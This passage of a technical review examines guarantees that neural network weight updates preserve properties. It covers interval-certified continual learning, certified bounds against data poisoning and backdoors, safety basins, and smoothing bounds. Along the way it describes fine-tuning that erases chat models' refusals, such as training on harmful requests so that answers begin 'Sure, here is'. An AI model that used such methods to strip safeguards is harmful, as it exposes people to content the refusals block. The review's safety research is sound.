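Training inside certified boxes is a few years older. In *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022) introduced InterContiNet, an algorithm for networks that learn one task after another. Such networks tend to lose earlier skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. InterContiNet stores a center and a radius for each weight. For each new task, it first trains the centers. It then sets the radii to the widest that fit inside the previous box and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. Each task's box lies inside the previous one, so the guaranteed minimum accuracy for every earlier task still holds.

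In one experiment on images of clothing, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, the guaranteed minimum accuracy on that task was about 90.5%. With the fraction set at 5%, the guaranteed minimum was below 5%, but measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. A low guaranteed minimum may therefore mean only that the bounds are loose, and here it poorly predicted accuracy under ordinary training.

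The next table gives measured accuracies, averaged over five tasks after the network had learned them all. Split-MNIST divides handwritten digits into five pairs, and Split-CIFAR10 divides ten kinds of objects the same way. Depending on the setting, the network is given the pair an image comes from, makes the same two-way classification for every pair, or assigns the image to one of the ten classes. The method Learning without Forgetting penalizes changes in outputs and offers no guarantee.

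| Dataset and method | Pair known | Same two-way question | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST, plain training | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| Split-MNIST, InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Split-MNIST, Learning without Forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| Split-CIFAR10, plain training | 64.7% | 69.2% | 15.6% |
| Split-CIFAR10, InterContiNet | 72.6% | 69.5% | 19.1% |
| Split-CIFAR10, Learning without Forgetting | 93.0% | 77.0% | 13.9% |

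InterContiNet forgot less than plain training in every column, but the method without a guarantee did better in four of the six comparisons. The guarantees on Split-CIFAR10 were also very weak, because Wołczyk and colleagues set the fraction at 10%. The guaranteed accuracy was therefore at most 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes and much worse than guessing between two.

InterContiNet had other weaknesses. Wołczyk and colleagues computed its guarantees on training data, estimating the worst-case accuracy from the last few batches. They could not use batch normalization, a common component, because nobody can bound in advance how its internal statistics will change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add that InterContiNet looks for any valid box rather than a large one, and that its boxes tend to collapse. They point to the learning rates it needed for the radii, which ranged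 from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. On two Split-MNIST tasks, their own method took 43 seconds, compared with 70 for InterContiNet and 16 for plain training.

A successor, *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024), uses a second network to generate the weight intervals, which makes larger datasets manageable. Its guarantee is less rigorous, because it holds only while a penalty term keeps the second network from drifting. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left HINT out of their comparisons because it has no hard limit on that drift.

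### What the newer experiments certified

On Split-MNIST, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network, though a small one, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Over 100 runs, its average accuracy at choosing among all the digits seen so far was competitive with that of methods without guarantees. It also kept more of its first-task accuracy than the other methods when classifying digits as odd or even. In both settings, every method lost accuracy as tasks accumulated. Storing old examples and recomputing the box around the current weights helped considerably.

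The main drawback was that the network became less able to learn. When it had to choose among all digits, a network whose weights were confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues noticed that a network trained on two digits becomes very confident that every image shows one of them, so its weights may have to change a lot before it can give any other answer. When they used a small sample of the second task to decide which weights to free and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of 15 to 18 points between runs. Without data from the future task, the best choice of frozen weights gave 39%. The method therefore works much better when a developer knows roughly what the next update is for, which makes it less attractive for unforeseen updates.

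For Split-CIFAR10, they trained all of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on the first task and then updated only the part that turns its internal features into an answer. The main text describes this part as the final linear layer, while the appendix describes a small multilayer network. Either way, the certificate covers no changes to the layers that produce the features.

The language experiments were narrower than the phrase "foundation model fine-tuning" suggests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took embedding models from OpenAI, Alibaba and other companies, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and froze them. They then trained one linear layer on the embeddings to detect hate speech in a dataset called Jigsaw. They certified a box for that layer under a limit on macro-accuracy, which averages the accuracy on hateful and harmless texts so that the rarer class counts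 equally, and then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The certificate covered only the linear layer's weights, of which there are about 6,000 in a layer with two outputs and 3,000 input features.

The certified floors on Jigsaw were nontrivial for all the models and datasets, and measured accuracy after the update exceeded them. Staying in the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. A second experiment used the same procedure to update an English sentiment classifier on other languages. The results were similar, and accuracy on the new language roughly matched that of a standard method without guarantees.

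A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds. When the input features are fixed and each class has its own weights, a single model in the region can give the correct class its lowest score and every other class its highest, so the bound for each input is exact. The good results are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on the layers below. They are still useful for some safety tools, since a content filter can consist of this kind of layer on top of a frozen model. They don't show whether a chatbot keeps refusing harmful requests, because none of these models generated text.

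### Bounding the weights that training can reach

Keeping the weights in a box requires control over the training run. A developer who trusts the training procedure but not all of the data can instead calculate which weights the procedure could produce. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) do this in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*. They assume that an attacker can alter up to n examples in each batch, and they track a box that contains every weight setting that could result.

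The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each training step, the algorithm bounds the gradient over every weight setting in the current box and every permitted change to the data. It then subtracts the learning rate times the largest possible gradient from the lower limits, and the learning rate times the smallest possible gradient from the upper limits. The final box contains every model that the attacker could have produced. Interval bounds over that box then give an upper limit on the damage, whether the attacker wanted to reduce overall accuracy, change a particular answer or plant a backdoor. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training also has to cap the size of each example's gradient, since otherwise one example could move the weights any distance.

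The box can quickly become much larger than the set of weights that training can reach. Suppose a model has a single weight w, starting at 0, and training pulls it toward the average of ten labels, all equal to 1. The attacker can shift one label by up to 1, so the average lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.5, the true range of w after ten steps is 0.2 wide, but the algorithm's box is 11.3 wide. Each step combines the lowest old weight with a gradient that only the highest old weight could produce, so the width grows by half every time, before the attacker's new influence is added.

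For this reason Sosnin and colleagues often need larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. In their most relevant experiment, they fine-tuned only a fully connected layer of a small retinal-scan classifier to recognize a new kind of abnormality. Each batch held 6,000 scans, of which 3,000 showed the new kind. An attacker would have had to mislabel about 600 of those 3,000 before the certified accuracy dropped to that of the model before fine-tuning. On handwritten digits with flipped labels, the box method never beat an older defense that trains 3,000 separate models and combines their votes. The older defense needs far more storage and a different way of training, while the box method analyzes an ordinary training run, typically in less than twice the usual time.

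The bounds depend on knowing the rest of the training procedure. *Abstract Gradient Training* extends the method to the removal of examples and assumes that the initial weights, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate stay fixed. The initial weights are usually fixed in fine-tuning, because it starts from a known model. But a developer who publishes a model does not know what data others will train it on, so these bounds can't replace a box that the weights must stay inside. The two can be used together when the data is mostly known. If the box of reachable weights fits inside a certified box, no permitted change to the data can break the specification, and no weights have to be moved back into the certified box.

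### Depth and large models

Interval bounds get looser as networks get deeper. If each layer only rotates a pair of signals by 45 degrees, the true uncertainty about either signal never exceeds about 1.4 times its original size. But interval arithmetic treats the two signals as if they varied independently, so it widens the bounds by a factor of about 1.4 at every layer. After 20 layers, the bounds are about 1,000 times as wide as at the start.

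A small change in an early layer passes through all of these inflations and a change in the last layer through none, so the search has to give early weights extremely narrow intervals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network the early layers become effectively frozen. They also write that their method can accommodate arbitrarily large models. This is true in that a developer can always freeze most of the model and certify the rest, but doing so does not help a company whose fine-tuning needs to change the middle layers.

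More precise shapes than boxes could reduce the problem. *Abstract Gradient Training* considers polytopes, which can represent two weights varying together, and exact encodings with integer variables, which require solving NP-hard problems. Language models add other difficulties. The basic interval method assumes that the nonlinear functions never decrease, but GELU needs special treatment because it dips slightly below zero before it rises. Attention also multiplies uncertain signals by one another, which widens the limits further.

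Even a perfect bound would need a suitable definition of the property to certify. Classification accuracy depends on one set of scores per input, but a refusal is a sequence of words, each dependent on the ones before. If only the last layer can change, a developer could certify that every word of one stored refusal remains the most likely next word. That certificate would cover one wording for each prompt, and only when the model always chooses the most likely word.

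### Sparing the developer a retest

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that certified regions could still make much of the retesting unnecessary. A developer computes the region once, and anyone can then check an update by comparing its weights with a list of limits, without the old test data or knowledge of how the training worked. If someone discovers a vulnerability in a system that has to stay online, the operator could immediately install a fix that lies inside the region.

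This argument is convincing for the specification in the certificate. The developer wouldn't need to rerun the Jigsaw test after every update to the hate-speech layer, as long as the texts still come from the same source. But the certificate doesn't cover the new task, so the developer still has to test that. It also doesn't cover hate speech in styles missing from Jigsaw, or other properties such as whether the filter treats dialects equally. Each of these needs its own specification and test data, and every additional box can only shrink the region in which all the guarantees hold.

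## Stability in most directions and in the worst direction

A certificate for a box covers every weight setting inside it, which is why nobody can yet compute a useful one for a whole language model. Adding random noise to the weights and running a safety test takes much less computation. Researchers who tried this found that the score often barely changes, even with a lot of noise. They call the region around a model where a measured score stays nearly constant a basin.

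How far a basin extends depends on the direction. Suppose a model has a billion weights and keeps refusing harmful requests as long as one particular weight stays within 1 of its original value. A random move is spread across all the weights, so it typically needs a length of about 31,600 to change that weight by 1. The worst possible move changes only that weight, so it needs a length of just 1. Training usually falls between the two. If an update changes that weight by 1% of the update's total length, refusals stop at a length of 100. Noise experiments measure the length of 31,600. A guarantee that covers every possible update can extend only to a length of 1, while a developer planning one particular update wants to know the length of 100.

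### Safety basins and the VISAGE score

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved the weights of four open chat models (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion weights) in random directions. They rescaled each direction layer by layer, so that a step of α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its length. At each step they gave the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests it failed to refuse. For all four models, this rate stayed low near the original weights and then rose almost vertically.

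Their VISAGE score is the average of 100 minus the attack success rate, for α between −0.5 and 0.5. A model that refused everything up to α = 0.4 on both sides and nothing beyond would score 80. (The published formula has an extra condition that, read literally, leaves out models that fail on every request. The same model would then score 100, however narrow its basin.)

LLaMA2 scored 85 and Vicuna 73. Peng and colleagues propose that a higher score predicts a safer model after fine-tuning. When they trained both models on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2's attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2% to 85%, and Vicuna's from 2.5% to 89%. LLaMA2 remained slightly safer, as predicted, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both had lost nearly all their safety.

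Peng and colleagues also conclude that a model stays safe as long as fine-tuning keeps it inside the basin. They define the basin by the attack success rate, so this is true by definition. It would help a developer only if there were another way to tell whether a model is still inside, such as measuring the length of the update.

The basin depends on the prompt as well as the weights. When Peng and colleagues removed the default system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) from an early Mistral model, its score fell from 74 to 21. They had only six prompts designed to trick LLaMA2. Four of them worked on the original model, but some slightly perturbed copies resisted them much better, so the original model was close to an edge for those prompts.

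### Noise, worst case and fine-tuning compared

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to general knowledge (MMLU), math (GSM8K) and coding (HumanEval), and again used AdvBench for safety. It added independent normal noise to every weight in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-weight Mistral model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at 100% up to a noise level (standard deviation) of 0.001. Math stayed at 84% and general knowledge at 76% up to 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, falling from 88% to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Larger Qwen models had wider basins, while the smallest, with half a billion weights, had no clear basin.

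A few random directions could be harmless by chance, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's AdvBench score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. Such tests work because, if 10% of directions were harmful, 44 directions drawn at random would all be harmless less than 1% of the time. The paper's noise levels are not quite consistent. In the raw data the safety score is constant only up to 0.001, and for a related result an appendix gives 0.03 where the main text gives 0.003. The figures would be consistent if 0.01 and 0.03 were both ten times too high. The test also covers only random directions, and training does not change the weights in random directions.

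Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, meaning the move of a given length that does the most damage. All abilities had collapsed by the smallest move in their plots, so the plots show that a collapse occurs but not how short a move can cause it. If the plots used the same spacing as the raw data, that smallest move had a length of about 44.

They then followed three fine-tuning directions in Qwen2.5-7B, stretching each to the same lengths as the noise:

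- The direction toward Qwen's official long-context version behaved much like a random one.
- One pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten steps on AdvBench data, which taught the model to begin with "Sure, here is", gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while other abilities survived.

Similarly, the safety basin was much narrower in the direction produced by training on code with hidden security flaws than in the one from training on secure code, but general knowledge held up equally well in both. A single update can therefore move a model out of its safety basin while keeping it inside the basin for general knowledge.

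Chen and colleagues conjecture from the long-context result that benign fine-tuning does no more damage than random noise, because fine-tuning, unlike noise, is meant to improve the model. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) gives some support for this. A random update of the same length as a real post-training update cut the model's accuracy on school math problems from 60% to 5%, while the real update did much better. So random directions are harmless only up to a certain length.

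But Chen and colleagues' own data contain a strong counterexample. They trained small GPT-2 models with several methods. They then measured how well the models predicted the kind of text they were originally trained on, using the loss after adding noise and after fine-tuning on C4, a collection of web pages. One method, GO, adds noise to the weights throughout training.

| Training method | Original loss | After noise of length 225 | After fine-tuning of length 2.3 |
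|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.05 | 3.68 | 7.13 |
| Weak continuous dropout | 3.06 | 3.25 | 8.89 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.19 | 4.55 |

If the units in the paper are right, fine-tuning did far more damage than noise a hundred times as long. Web pages are hardly malicious data. The middle row is a problem whatever the units, because dropout made the model more tolerant of noise and yet more forgetful under fine-tuning. GO did reduce both kinds of damage, so widening a basin may still be worthwhile. (A wide basin is closely related to a flat minimum, and the case for flatness has difficulties of its own.)

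### What the smoothing theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any update, including a malicious one. It comes from randomized smoothing, a technique that other researchers developed to protect classifiers against manipulated inputs. Let p be the average score, between 0 and 1, of the original model when noise of level σ is added to its weights. If an update changes the weights by Δθ, the updated model with the same kind of noise has an average score of at least

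Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where ‖Δθ‖ is the straight-line length of the update and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

In Chen and colleagues' example, σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28. An update of length 0.001 leaves a guaranteed safety score of Φ(1.28 − 0.33), or about 0.83. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a length of 0.0038. At 0.01, which they list as the size of the guaranteed region, it is only 0.02, too low to be useful. A higher p would help a little. If 100,000 noisy trials had all been safe, the test would support a p of about 0.99995, and the guarantee would fall to 0.5 at a length of 0.012.

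The noise itself is much longer. Its squared length is the sum of the squared changes to the weights, averaging about σ² per weight, so with d weights its length is about σ√d. Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, so the length is about 260, or 68,000 times 0.0038. Measured lengths follow the same rule. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), noise in part of a 14-billion-weight model had a length of about 202 at level 0.002 and about 404 at level 0.004.

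The gap arises because noise moves the model very little in any one direction. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) points out that the distance such noise moves the model along a fixed direction does not depend on the number of weights. Here that distance is typically about 0.003, so surviving noise of length 260 shows only that the model can survive moves of about that size in its most sensitive direction.

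The bound is also the best possible from p and σ alone, so a stronger guarantee has to use some other fact about the network. Suppose a model is safe exactly when it has moved less than 0.0038 along one particular direction. Noise of level 0.003 leaves it safe 90% of the time. An update of 0.0038 along that direction moves it to the threshold, where the same noise leaves it safe half the time, which matches the bound.

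A larger model does not close the gap by itself. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to have better guarantees because their basins are wider. They found that the basin of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B. Doubling σ would double the guaranteed distance, but only from 0.0038 to 0.0077.

The theorem also covers only the noise-averaged model. If fine-tuning ends in a pocket of unsafe weights with a radius of 100, noise of length 260 almost always carries the model out of the pocket, so the average safety score under noise can be excellent. A company that deploys the fine-tuned weights as they are would still deploy an unsafe model. To benefit from the theorem, it would have to add noise before deployment. Chen and colleagues suggest that a single random draw is enough in practice, and they cite a second theorem that one draw rarely scores much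 below the average. But this second theorem requires a limit on how quickly the score can change with the weights, and a pass-or-fail score that jumps has no such limit.

### How long real updates are

Chen and colleagues measured the distances between several versions of Qwen models:

| Update | Length |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on AdvBench, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
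| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model to chat model | 25.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its long-context version | 152.06 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to DeepSeek's distilled version | 358.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,820.83 |

Even the shortest is 18 times longer than 0.0038, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for any of them. If the appendix's noise level of 0.03 were correct, the guarantee would reach 0.038, which is still too short to cover any of them.

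Chen and colleagues calculate that noise at σ = 0.003 has a length of 251, counting 7 billion weights. They compare these update lengths with that figure and conclude that common fine-tuning stays within the basin. The DeepSeek update doesn't fit that conclusion. The comparison also has a more basic problem, because 251 is a distance along random directions and is weak evidence about other directions. The shortest update in the table, for example, comes from the data meant to remove the model's safety.

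In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much the direction of a weight update matters. Shiromani defines an update's leverage as the KL divergence it causes, to second order, divided by the KL divergence from a random change of the same length. Long stretches of pretraining had a leverage of about 1, so they changed outputs on ordinary prose about as much as a random change of the same length would. Leverage was about 5 for supervised fine-tuning, 400 to 1,500 for reinforcement learning, and 400 to 23,000 for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

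For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change's length, so a DPO update with the typical leverage of about 3,600 changes outputs as much as a random change 60 times as long. The DPO updates were only 0.01% to 0.1% as long as the weight vector, so random changes would have to be about 0.6% to 6% as long to have the same effect. Leverage measures how much outputs change, not whether the change is harmful, and developers often use DPO to make models safer. Still, these results make random noise a poor guide to how much a training update of a given length can change outputs.

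### How a smooth change can look like a cliff

Some of the steepness at a basin's edge comes from how the tests are scored. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose a model's weights move along a path from λ = 0 to λ = 1, and at the start of its answer to a harmful request, the logit for complying minus the logit for refusing rises steadily as −4 + 8λ. If these are the only two options, the probability of complying is 2% at λ = 0, 12% at 0.25, 50% at 0.5 and 98% at 1.

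The logit gap changes at a constant rate, but a model that always chooses the more likely option switches from refusing at λ = 0.49 to complying at λ = 0.51. Peng and colleagues tested their models this way, so each prompt could only count as a success or a failure. A developer who measured the probabilities instead would have seen the risk grow sixfold by λ = 0.25, when the test still showed perfect safety.

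This explains the jump on a single prompt, but only partly explains the jump across a whole benchmark. If different prompts switched at points spread evenly between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.8, the attack success rate would rise gradually. A steep rise means that many prompts switch at about the same distance, which is a finding about both the model and the benchmark. AdvBench may make a steep rise more likely because many of its requests are similar.

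Peng and colleagues found that general abilities decline gradually under noise and concluded that only safety has a basin. Chen and colleagues disagree, and attribute the contrast to Peng and colleagues' use of likelihood to measure abilities. They accept that the landscape is smooth when they score models this way.

Chen and colleagues deny, though, that basins are merely a product of thresholds. In one test they asked Qwen2.5-7B for a plan to hack a government database, first with its original weights and then with each of nine draws of noise added to them. The model always chose the most likely next word, so only the noise could change its answers. The wording varied, and one answer included an offer to explain good security practice, but all ten were refusals. They call this semantic stability.

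This shows that the noise was strong enough to change some words. It doesn't rule out thresholds, because the printed answers all begin with the same apology and the same "can't assist". The logit gap may have been too large for the noise to overcome in the opening, but small in later choices of wording.

Research on math and coding also suggests that behavior can change a lot inside a basin. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added noise of level 0.005 to the weights of Qwen2.5 models and found that some noisy copies were better than the original at particular tasks and worse at others. Such copies were more common around larger models. Selecting the best copies and combining their answers by vote raised accuracy substantially. Gan and Isola argue that large models are surrounded by models that specialize in different tasks. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*,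 Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) got similar gains by adding fixed random offsets to the logits instead, with the same selection and voting. On a set of competition math problems, one model's accuracy rose from 63.3% to 81.3% with logit offsets and to 74.7% with weight noise. Their analysis also indicates that small weight changes act mainly by shifting the logits, which fits the threshold explanation well.

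### Narrow basins and sharp edges

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) locates harmful directions relative to the alignment direction, which runs from a base model without safety training to its aligned chat version. Llama-2-7B stayed safe over long distances along the alignment direction but quickly became unsafe along directions obtained by fine-tuning on harmful data. Yang and colleagues call this shape a narrow safety basin. The harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006, so *AsFT* treats the perpendicular part of an update as dangerous and penalizes it during training.

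That inference is weak because, in a space with billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Two independent random directions in 7 billion dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.00001. (Yang and colleagues report 0.0085 for their random directions, which is far too high for independent random vectors in that many dimensions.) Harmful directions may well be perpendicular to the alignment direction, but so were the random directions in the earlier basin experiments, and models stayed safe along them, so most perpendicular directions are not harmful.

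The method still worked well. When 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B fine-tuned with the method gave unsafe answers to 4.0% of malicious requests, compared with 17.6% after plain fine-tuning, with the same accuracy on the intended task. Because the penalty covers nearly every direction, some of this benefit may come from keeping the update small. Lisa, an earlier method that also limits how far the weights drift, lowered the rate only to 16.8%. This suggests that the direction may matter too, although the two methods differ in other ways.

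In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the edge of the basin as a step at which safety collapses. They warn that one large update can cross it where many small ones might not. But small updates in the same direction add up, and curvature can also make training drift toward a sensitive direction. To see which data cause the most harm, they selected 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, by the size of the gradient each one produced, and fine-tuned two models on them. They then computed VISAGE along 100 random directions.

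| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | LLaMA-3.1-8B: VISAGE | LLaMA-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Medium gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

Within each model, a lower score went with a higher attack success rate. But each fine-tuned model lost only part of its safety, as if training had pushed some prompts past their switching points but not others. A sharp drop in safety along random directions evidently doesn't mean that benign fine-tuning preserves safety until it suddenly destroys it.

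The comparison between the two models also conflicts with the original use of VISAGE, in which a higher score before fine-tuning should mean a safer model afterward. Qwen had the higher score, but LLaMA had the lower attack success rate after all three kinds of training. Bach and colleagues set the noise range separately for each model, which may make the scores hard to compare. A developer choosing between models would face the same difficulty.

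## What flatness and volume say about a solution

The width of a basin measures how far a model can move in weight space before a test score changes. Some researchers go further and argue that the shape of the low-loss region around a model shows what kind of solution it has learned, and therefore how it will handle new inputs. If they were right, geometry could provide evidence about a model's dispositions that its outputs on the tested inputs cannot.

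The hardest case for this idea is a pair of models that have equal loss on the measured data and differ only on other inputs. In the earlier toy model with weights w and v, for example, v = 0 and v = −0.6 give identical outputs on every test prompt, but the model with v = −0.6 refuses far less often on some untested prompts.

### Sharpness and the rescaling objection

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction. Sharpness usually means either λ_max or the largest rise in loss within some radius ρ of the model. Near a minimum, the largest rise is about ½λ_max·ρ², so the two measures are nearly equivalent. A flat minimum is one with low sharpness.

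There are two common arguments that flat minima generalize better. The first is that new data shift the loss surface slightly, which raises the loss only a little at a flat minimum. The second, which *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) traces to work from the 1990s, is that flat minima take less information to describe. If every weight can be off by 0.1 without harm, a few digits per weight are enough, and solutions with short descriptions should overfit less. The shift argument looks weak for the toy pair. The loss depends on v for the untested prompts but not for the tested ones, so one surface is not a slightly shifted copy of the other.

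Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), which is that rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the curvature of its loss without changing its outputs. In the earlier one-neuron network a·relu(wx), suppose the target output is 1 at x = 1 and the loss is half the squared error. At any minimum, λ_max equals w² + a², which is 2 at (1, 1) but about a million at the equivalent setting (1000, 0.001). They prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer can be made arbitrarily sharp in this way, provided its Hessian is not zero.

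Measuring flatness by volume fails for a different reason. For the same networks, "Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets" proves that the connected region where the loss stays within ε of the minimum always has infinite volume, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure. In the one-neuron case, the region is a strip along the curve wa = 1 that gets thinner but never ends and has infinite area.

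Adaptive sharpness addresses the rescaling objection by letting each weight move only in proportion to its size. Under this measure, both settings of the one-neuron network have a curvature of 2. It is only a partial fix for transformers, because it doesn't account for the attention symmetry in which an arbitrary invertible matrix mixes many weights at once.

### Tests of adaptive sharpness

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts errors. They used a rank correlation that equals 1 if the sharper of two models always makes more errors and −1 if it always makes fewer. For 200 convolutional networks trained on small images, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness used. For 200 vision transformers, one version gave −0.68, so the sharper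 models tended to do better. Sharpness did correlate with errors among convolutional networks trained with the same data augmentation, which may explain why earlier, narrower studies found more support for sharpness as a predictor.

The study also covered 72 versions of CLIP, an image model, most of them fine-tuned with different settings. The flatter versions consistently did worse on unusual images such as sketches. High learning rates coincided with flat minima, but they also moved the models further from the robust features of the original model.

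Their experiment on BERT, an older language model, comes closest to the toy pair. It used 50 copies that another group had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with only the random seed varying between copies. All the copies did about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, so sharpness could not separate the copies that relied on shared words from those that did so less.

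A better definition of sharpness may not solve this. Andriushchenko and colleagues analyzed a simple linear model in which average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the sizes of the coefficients, while worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the size of the largest one. In this model, the solution (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter than (½, ½, ½, ½) on average (1 against 2) but sharper in the worst case (1 against ½). Average sharpness suits data that depend on a few features and worst-case sharpness suits data that depend on many, so choosing between them requires already knowing something about the data.

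*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) reports a similarly mixed result for two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, flatness provably implies good generalization. In others, some of the flattest models generalize badly. Training methods that seek flatness still find models that generalize well in some of these latter settings, so flatness cannot be the whole reason those methods work.

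### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses a subtler measure of shape. It asks how quickly the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss gets smaller. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted this idea to individual trained networks. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

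V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

Suppose a model has one weight and the loss is w². The loss is below ε when |w| < ε^(1/2), so the acceptable interval has length 2ε^(1/2) and λ = ½. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum, a model with d weights has λ = d/2. A lower λ means the data leave the weights more freedom. Rescaling does not change λ. In the one-neuron example, the data fix only the product wa, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001).

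The theory connects λ to learning through Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner doesn't follow one path through weight space. It gives every weight setting a probability according to how well that setting fits the data. After n examples, the negative log of the probability of a region is, up to smaller terms and a constant shared by all regions,

nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. Between two solutions with equal loss, the learner therefore prefers the one with the lower λ. With 10,000 examples and coefficients of 10 and 12, the odds are roughly 10,000² to 1, or a hundred million to one. This preference is also fragile, because a loss advantage of only 0.0018 nats per example for the other solution would cancel it.

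The coefficient λ does not distinguish the two models in the toy pair. If the loss is the KL divergence from the current model's outputs on the test prompts, it determines w but leaves v free, so λ is ½ whether v is 0 or −0.6.

### Developing structure in language models

Researchers estimate λ by training the model further with added noise, holding the weights loosely near their starting point, and measuring how much the loss rises on average. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked this estimate through the training of small transformers. Most of the stages it marked coincided with interpretable changes in the models' structure and behavior. The estimate is less well justified when training pauses at a saddle, a point from which the loss can still fall in some directions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the volume near a saddle does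 not shrink to zero, so λ is not properly defined there.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked such estimates against a mechanism they had identified independently. They switched off parts of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, and edited its internal signals to find 26 components that complete nested brackets. They then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training.

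At the end of training, ranking components by their estimated coefficient agreed fairly well with ranking them by how much their removal changed the predictions (a correlation of 0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. During training, changes in a component's total Fisher information correlated with changes in its importance (a median of 0.51). But comparing each component's Fisher information with the importance of the typical component gave almost the same figure, 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflected a trend across the whole model rather than the formation of a particular mechanism.

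Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ. The noise moved each weight by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions, and a restraint strong enough to prevent this left almost no information about the data. When they kept the weights where predictions stayed the same, ordinary Fisher curvature accounted for nearly the whole estimate, and at one setting the quartic correction contributed about 0.03%. The estimates may still be useful, but the distinction between w² and w⁴, which motivates much of the theory, barely affected them.

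### Two bracket rules that fit the same data

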